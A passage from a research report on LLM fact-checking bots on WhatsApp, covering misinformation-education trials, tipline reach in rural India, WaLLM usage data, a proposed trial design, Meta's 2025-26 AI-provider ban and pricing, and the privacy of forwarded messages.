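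A longer course did much better. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run with a state agency in 583 villages in Bihar, involving about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18. Over 14 weeks, pupils in some villages had four 90-minute classes on health misinformation, with homework, while those in the other villages learned conversational English. The health classes improved pupils' ability to judge news and decide whether to share it by 0.32 standard deviations.

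Four months later, the researchers surveyed 2,059 of the pupils again and found that most of the gain remained. The pupils were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political stories, although the classes had not covered politics. Their parents had improved too. Amar and colleagues credit repetition, classmates and the authority of a teacher, none of which a single exchange with a bot provides.

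In South Africa, Zimbabwe and Bihar, people took in the specific facts they were given, but learning a general skill took either a course at school or months in which people were paid to pay attention. A bot's reply to one forwarded message is much closer to Kubatana's single message than to a course, so its main benefit to the family group will come from being right about that message.

### Who hears about a fact-check at all

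Trials deliver material directly to the people they recruit, but outside a trial, fact-checks have to reach the groups where a rumour is spreading without that help. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) reports that fact-checks were almost entirely absent from the viral text, images, videos and links its researchers examined in three regions, even though professional fact-checkers had already debunked much of the misinformation in these groups. The data suggested that the fact-checks never reached the groups, rather than that people saw them and ignored them.

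Rural India is especially hard for fact-checkers to reach. Seelam, Paul Choudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks are for the Top 0.1%*, interviewed 12 prominent Indian fact-checking organisations about serving rural users. The organisations publish in local languages and work with networks of freelance local reporters, but they described severe obstacles that limited the scale of their work and the response from rural users. The 0.1% in the title appears in quotation marks and is probably a figure of speech rather than an estimate. The interviews are good evidence of what fact-checkers find difficult, but villagers might give other reasons for not using fact-checks.

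The need for fact-checking may be greater in rural areas because many users there are new to social media. Shahid, Mare and Vashistha (2022) write in *Examining Source Effects on Perceptions of Fake News in Rural India* that new users in low-income communities of the Global South are more likely to believe what they see online and may lack the skills to verify it.

Local rumours add to the problem. Meedan's *The case for collaborations of fact-checkers and grassroots newsrooms* reports that The Quint's team, working with local newsrooms, noticed false stories from the cities eventually reaching the villages. Other rumours were specific to one region. In Assam, where the government was compiling a register of citizens, some people hesitated to accept COVID-19 treatment because they feared being sent to a detention centre. An archive built in Delhi or an LLM trained mostly on national news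 is unlikely to cover that rumour.

The Quint's team also explored putting fact-checks on local radio, and local television channels showed some of its videos. Radio and television reach people without smartphones, which bots cannot do. When Badrinathan's staff sampled homes in Bihar in 2019, only 20% had an eligible participant, meaning someone with their own phone, WhatsApp and six months of working internet. Access has grown since, but only one in ten pupils in the later classroom trial owned a phone.

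Surveys of online news users leave out most people in places like rural Bihar. Jaidka and colleagues cite a survey of English-speaking online news users in India, in which 82% used WhatsApp and 57% worried about telling real news from fake. These respondents are the people most likely to find a fact-checking bot on their own, so the share of them who would use an AI chatbot to check a story is a poor guide to how many villagers in Bihar would.

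### What people ask a bot that takes any question

A tipline's records contain only messages from people who wanted something checked. A bot that answers anything gives a better idea of how often people want that. *WaLLM* (Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues, 2025) describes such a bot, also called WaLLM, which was built with models from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran on WhatsApp. Users found it by word of mouth in Pakistan, Sudan and African communities in the United States. The analysis covers 96 people over 11 months.

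The researchers classified 360 typed messages from the first three months. Health and well-being was the most common subject, at 28%. Only 43 messages (12%) asked the bot to verify something, such as whether mRNA vaccines could be put into vegetables. That share is between the two estimates for Grok on X.

This 12% is a rough figure that mostly reflects the habits of a few heavy users, because eight of the 96 people sent 83% of all typed messages during the study. WaLLM accepted only text, whereas most of the tips that Brazilians sent to fact-checkers were videos, images or links. The service was in English, but about 2% of messages were in other languages such as Arabic or Urdu, and those users first asked whether the bot would understand.

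Health questions can matter as much as rumours even when the user is not asking to verify a claim. One user asked how soon someone can travel after gallstone surgery. Operators who let a fact-checking bot take any question should expect many like this, and an archive of political fact-checks will not answer them.

About 9% of WaLLM's answers were unacceptable, meaning that they were wrong, or were out of date and too vague for the user to notice. These errors concerned current news, local context, online content, product details and the bot itself. Rumours sent to a tipline often concern the first three. For nearly two-thirds of the unacceptable answers, or about 6% of all answers, users did not correct the bot, rephrase the question or ask for another answer. Eltigani and colleagues checked whether this was because people were just trying out the bot, but most of the unchallenged errors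 came well after a user's first sessions.

For nearly two months the bot also sent out a popular question every day. About twice as many people were active on those days as on others, but the researchers did not choose the days at random, so the messages may not have caused all of the difference. Of 47 continuing users, 33 had their last session during this period. In Zimbabwe, too, the response weakened as the messages became more frequent.

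### The missing trial

Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of a live LLM fact-checking bot inside a messaging app, but the team behind the South African trial originally wanted to evaluate a WhatsApp chatbot that would let Zimbabweans check likely misinformation. According to EGAP, the team asked Africa Check to help decide which claims the bot should flag, and Africa Check asked the team to evaluate its work as well.

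Each existing experiment has only part of the design needed. Jaidka and colleagues randomised access to a live chatbot and found no advantage a week later, but they ran the experiment inside a web survey. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) let participants ask a live chatbot with web search as many questions as they liked about headlines from the previous six months. Unlike the screenshots in the 2023 experiment, which had left some people worse off, the chatbot helped people judge headlines. However, its wrong verdicts also significantly changed what they believed.

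*Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2023) shows that a trial inside a messaging app is practical. A scripted chatbot on Facebook Messenger showed 15,292 people true and false posts and asked which they would share. Fact-check labels on the false posts made no difference, although similar labels had cut sharing by about a quarter in the United States. A reminder to think about accuracy reduced the intended sharing of false posts by 2.3 percentage points. People were more willing to share false posts privately on Messenger than publicly on their timeline, while the opposite held for true posts.

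Operators would benefit most from comparing an immediate verdict from an LLM with a later one from a person. An operator could run the LLM on every incoming message and send its verdict at once to a random half of the users. It would tell the other half that a fact-checker was checking the claim, then send them the human finding when it was ready. A day later, and again after a week, the operator would ask everyone how true they thought the claim was and whether they had passed it on.

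Because the LLM would judge the messages of both groups, researchers could later pick out those it had got wrong. Comparing the two groups on those messages would show the harm of a wrong verdict, and comparing them on the rest would show the benefit of a fast, correct one. If q is the share of verdicts that are right, then

net effect = q × gain from a right verdict − (1 − q) × loss from a wrong one

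Fact-checkers would have to review every verdict quickly and correct the wrong ones, which is also the least the operator would owe its users.

Harm from the LLM's wrong answers is harder to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs about 15.7 / d² people. For an effect as large as the gain in knowledge in Zimbabwe (0.26), each group needs 232 people. If the LLM is wrong one time in ten, only a tenth of the messages can be used to measure harm, so each group needs 2,320 people with an answer on record. If half drop out, as in South Africa, the operator has to enrol about 9,300 people across both groups.

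Dubawa's bot has about 250 users, too few for this trial. The 58 tiplines on Meedan's Check served about 2,500 people each in 2025, so several would have to run it together. Fátima and AIFA probably each have enough traffic to run it alone.

Measuring the main result would take only a few weeks of messages. Testing whether people come to depend on the bot would take longer, perhaps six months, as in South Africa. That trial would end with a test on new claims, half of them true, several weeks after users had lost access to the bot. Forwarding will remain the weakest measure, since encryption hides it from researchers. Researchers could use the Zimbabwean method of two lists, or put a different link in each reply and count how many other people open it.

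## WhatsApp's rules, prices and handling of data

Anyone who runs an LLM fact-checking bot on WhatsApp, for a trial or permanently, reaches users through the WhatsApp Business API. Meta decides who may use the API and what each reply costs, and it changed both the access rules and the prices between October 2025 and October 2026.

### Which chatbots may use WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025 Meta introduced business terms that bar "AI Providers" from the interface starting 15 January 2026. The clause, reprinted by 9to5Mac, applies to developers of LLMs, general-purpose assistants and similar technologies when the AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer. Meta alone decides which services fit that description. According to Blockport's *Meta to open WhatsApp Business API to rival AI chatbots in Brazil*, Meta has argued that it did not design the interface for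 AI chatbots and that they strain its systems.

Eltigani and colleagues note that OpenAI and Perplexity retired their WhatsApp assistants. Meta AI remained on the app. The team's research bot, WaLLM, ran before the ban, and a similar bot would now break WhatsApp's rules in most countries.

People in India who want to compare two general-purpose assistants now have to leave WhatsApp to do it. This makes it harder to get a second opinion, which can reveal that an answer is doubtful. On X, for example, Grok and Perplexity sometimes contradict each other.

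### What regulators decided

Competition authorities objected because Meta had shut out rivals of its own assistant. Their cases concerned the market for AI assistants and did not depend on whether chatbots' answers were accurate.

The chatbot makers Luzia and Zapia complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, in November 2025 (CADE, 2026). CADE's investigators suspended the new terms in January. A court injunction blocked the suspension, but a federal judge lifted the injunction, finding that the ban would give Meta AI an artificial monopoly inside WhatsApp. Meta reopened access in March but charged for it. In April, CADE upheld a fine against Meta and decided that chatbots should operate without additional charges.

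The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025. Meta let rivals back onto WhatsApp for a fee in March 2026, but Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, said the fee was too high for them to sustain. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access on the old terms (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, and Ribera's *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) gives June 2029 as the latest end date. The Commission rejected Meta's argument about technical strain, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

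Italy's competition authority had already acted when the Commission extended its case to Italy in April. The table summarises Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), which Meta updated on 15 October.

| Market | Outside general-purpose chatbots | Meta's special charge per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Open | 16 February to 12 May 2026, none since |
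| The other 29 countries of the European Economic Area | Open | 11 March to 12 May 2026, none since |
| Brazil | Open | Since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Open | None |
| India, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, South Africa, Nigeria, Venezuela | Closed | Not applicable |

The Brazilian fee is hard to reconcile with CADE's April decision, unless a later ruling changed the position. Blockport reports that some developers hesitated to return because of the fees. Users can therefore be left with only Meta AI even after a regulator reopens the app to other developers.

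The News International's *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI agents* (2026) describes a limited Android test in September that let users connect an outside AI agent to WhatsApp and message it like a contact. If Meta releases this widely, people willing to set it up could choose which agent to ask for a second opinion.

### Whether a fact-checking bot counts

Most fact-checking bots probably fall outside the ban. An archive-based bot such as Fátima offers a newsroom's findings and uses an LLM to deliver them. Without the model, Fátima could still return links to articles, as its first version did.

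Meta also expects organisations to use AI in their replies. Its price list has a category for replies written by people or outside AI systems. In September it released a tool to help businesses connect AI products to WhatsApp (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds simplified third-party AI support to WhatsApp*). Malaysia's AIFA was still on WhatsApp eight days after the ban took effect.

A bot that searches the open web and reaches its own verdicts would not work without an LLM, so Meta could reasonably call AI its primary function. Meta would be more likely to do so if the bot also answered questions about recipes or homework. PPC Land's *EU pushes Meta toward interim measures over WhatsApp AI lockout* describes the Commission as drawing a similar line between specialised bots, which do one task, and general-purpose assistants.

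The wording therefore favours services whose verdicts people have already decided, although Meta did not write it for that reason. But Meta interprets its own clause, so an operator can't be certain of keeping access, and losing it would do the most damage in the week before an election.

Operators in some countries can check whether Meta classifies them as AI providers. The automatic notice that confirms delivery of a message includes a price category, and Meta uses a separate one for general-purpose AI. If a Brazilian fact-checker's replies are in that category, Meta regards it as an AI provider. An Indian fact-checker cannot check this way, because Meta does not offer that category of access in India.

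### What a bot costs to run

In July Meta (2026) announced that from 1 October it would charge for every reply an organisation sends within the 24-hour window. Replies had been free since November 2024. The charge is the same whether a volunteer or an outside AI system wrote the reply, and it is separate from the special charge for AI providers. Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists 1,000 free replies a month for each phone number. After that, the price depends on the user's country. It is 0.68 US cents in Brazil. For India, *WhatsApp Business API pricing October 2026*, a guide from the software vendor Mixdesk, gives 0.14 cents.

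Suppose an archive-based bot in Brazil receives 10,000 messages in a month and replies twice to each, first with an acknowledgement and then with an LLM's answer. Meta estimates that AI processing costs about 2 cents a message with a simple model and 9 cents with a complex one.

delivery: (20,000 − 1,000) × $0.0068 = $129.20

simple model: 10,000 × $0.02 = $200

complex model: 10,000 × $0.09 = $900

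The total is about $330 to $1,030 a month. In India, delivery would cost $26.60 and the total would be about $227 to $927. Neither total includes staff, servers or the fees of any company that connects the bot to WhatsApp.

The LLM makes up most of the bill, and Meta has a reason to overestimate it. Since August, Meta has sold its own AI agent for businesses at about 4 to 5 cents a message, including delivery, and its LLM cost estimates appear in a comparison with that product. Qazi and colleagues' estimate for GPT-4o works out to about 0.2 cents a claim. A bot that gives the model several retrieved articles needs more processing, but a short answer from an archive may well cost less than 2 cents.

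Each useful answer costs more than each reply. With the invented shares used earlier for an archive's coverage and accuracy, 10,000 messages produced 1,880 useful answers, which would cost about 18 to 55 cents each at $330 to $1,030 a month. Filtering out greetings and spam before they reach the LLM would lower the cost.

Many newsrooms can afford these sums, but the billing rules could surprise a small one. If an operator has no payment method on file, Meta delivers the 1,000 free replies and then no more that month. At AIFA's launch rate of 2,140 messages a day, a bot that sent one reply to each message would reach that limit in about 11 hours.

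Once the 24-hour window has closed, an operator has to use templates, which the free allowance doesn't cover. *What the WhatsApp Business API costs in India (2026)* lists a price of 0.115 rupees for a template that Meta classes as informational and 0.8631 rupees for one it classes as marketing. An operator who sent out fact-checks that nobody requested, as Africa Check did in its trial, would pay 14,950 rupees at the lower price and about 112,200 at the higher one for thirteen fortnightly messages to 10,000 people.

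### Asking Meta AI from inside a chat

Meta AI is free, and users don't have to save a phone number to use it. Until 2025, someone who wanted it to check a message had to forward the message to the assistant and type a question. Storyboard18's *WhatsApp trials ‘Ask Meta AI’ feature for real-time fact-checking of messages* (2025) describes a shortcut called Ask Meta AI, which was in test versions of WhatsApp for Android and iPhone by that September. The user selects a message, chooses Ask Meta AI, and confirms before anything is sent to the assistant.

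Storyboard18 expected a wider release after more testing. A test version from 2025 is weak evidence of which countries have the shortcut at the end of 2026, especially since Meta often changes features after testing them.

In a 2026 NewsGuard test, Meta AI repeated more false claims in Mandarin than in English. The test is only a rough guide to Meta AI's verdicts on forwarded messages, because NewsGuard chose claims on one subject and wrote its own questions. A forwarded message contains the rumour's own wording and may include a photograph.

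Outsiders could test the shortcut itself wherever it is available by sending a few hundred Hindi or Portuguese forwards with known answers, half of them true, from ordinary phones. They would need to include new rumours, since Meta AI may find published fact-checks of older ones.

The shortcut to Meta AI could also leave fact-checkers knowing less about which claims people doubt. When someone forwards a rumour to a tipline, the newsroom learns that it is spreading, sometimes before it appears in any public group. If they ask Meta AI instead, only Meta learns this. If people switch because the assistant is quicker, fact-checkers will get fewer early warnings and write fewer fact-checks, and Meta AI will then have less evidence to find. Meta could reduce this harm by regularly giving fact-checkers lists of the claims people ask about most, without any users' details.

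### What fact-checkers get from Meta

Meta supplies the interface that tiplines run on, lists their numbers in its directory and has paid for some of their work through grants.

Meta has a larger role in fact-checkers' finances through its third-party fact-checking programme, which began in 2016. Meta pays independent organisations to rate public posts on its social networks, and shows posts rated false to fewer people. The programme can't label private WhatsApp messages, but it helps pay the journalists whose articles fill the archives, so bots depend on it indirectly. If Meta cut this funding, an archive-based bot would have fewer answers to give, however good its LLM was.

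Meta ended the programme in the United States in 2025 and replaced it with a system modelled on X's Community Notes. Fact-checkers in India and Brazil kept their contracts at that point because the decision applied only to the United States, but they learned that Meta could end the programme in a whole country on its own. Those that run a WhatsApp bot now depend on Meta for income and for access to WhatsApp, and Meta also sets the prices they pay.

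None of the evidence here shows that Meta influences fact-checkers' verdicts. The risk of depending on Meta is easier to see in how freely a newsroom can speak publicly about Meta AI's mistakes. An organisation could limit this risk by finding other funders, running its bot on a second app such as Telegram, and keeping its archive on its own servers.

### Where a forwarded message goes

The three services inside WhatsApp that can warn someone about a message handle its text differently.

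| | Tipline | Meta AI | Scam Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the check | The user forwards a message | The user shares a message and asks | The phone scans messages from non-contacts, if the user has turned the feature on |
| Who receives the text | The operator, and often an LLM company | Meta | Nobody outside the phone |
| What it looks for | A claim to check | Whatever the user asks | Signs of fraud |

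Scam Alert reveals the least information, and only the user sees its warning. But it depended on people sharing private messages, because Meta trained the model on patterns in scam conversations that users had reported (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta outlines updated scam alert system coming to WhatsApp*).

Under a 2024 version of WhatsApp's data processing terms, the tipline operator is the "controller", legally responsible for how it uses personal data, and WhatsApp processes the data on its behalf. If the operator sends the text to an outside LLM, as Aos Fatos does with OpenAI's model, the LLM's provider handles the data too. People who trust a small newsroom may not realise this, so the bot should tell them before they forward anything.

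WhatsApp's business messaging policy lets operators use the data WhatsApp gives them about a user only as far as is reasonably necessary to support messaging with that person. A tipline therefore can't pass its users' numbers to a political campaign. The limit does not cover the content of the conversations, so operators can archive tips and compare them with later ones, subject to privacy law and their own promises.

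The same policy restricts health information where local regulations require special protection for it. This could affect a fact-checking bot that accepts any question. Besides forwarding general rumours, such as one about vinegar and the coronavirus, users may disclose medical details by asking about recovery from their own surgery.

### People who never agreed

When someone forwards a relative's message to a tipline or Meta AI, a newsroom or Meta receives text that the relative may have written for only a few family members. Both services ask for consent only from the person who shares the message. End-to-end encryption can't prevent a recipient from passing it on.

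A forwarded message doesn't show who wrote it, which protects the uncle if he wrote only about the voter list. That protection fails if he signed the message, gave a phone number, mentioned a neighbour's illness or recorded it as a voice note. A screenshot can show the names and pictures of everyone who was talking. CheckMate's software tries to extract the sender's name from screenshots, which helps to identify scammers but also puts a relative's name in a searchable record.

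Data protection law generally lets people ask a data controller what it holds about them, and WhatsApp's terms provide for such requests. The uncle is unlikely to make one because he doesn't know the tipline has his message. An operator that has only the text usually can't find him to ask for consent. The duty to protect him therefore falls almost entirely on the operator.

Operators could remove names and phone numbers before they store a tip or send it to an LLM, and ask users to crop screenshots. They could also delete each text after answering it unless a second, unrelated person sends the same one, because a rumour will usually arrive again and a private quarrel probably won't. But in the Brazilian records, most sets of similar items contained only one item. This rule would delete most of these single items, including some rumours that the tipline had caught early. The operator could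 store a hash of each deleted text to recognise exact copies later.

Researchers who study tipline records face the same problem, because a message can identify someone even without a phone number. The Indian records from 2021 included pleas for help. A newsroom that shares such records should remove those messages first, since they contain no claim to check.
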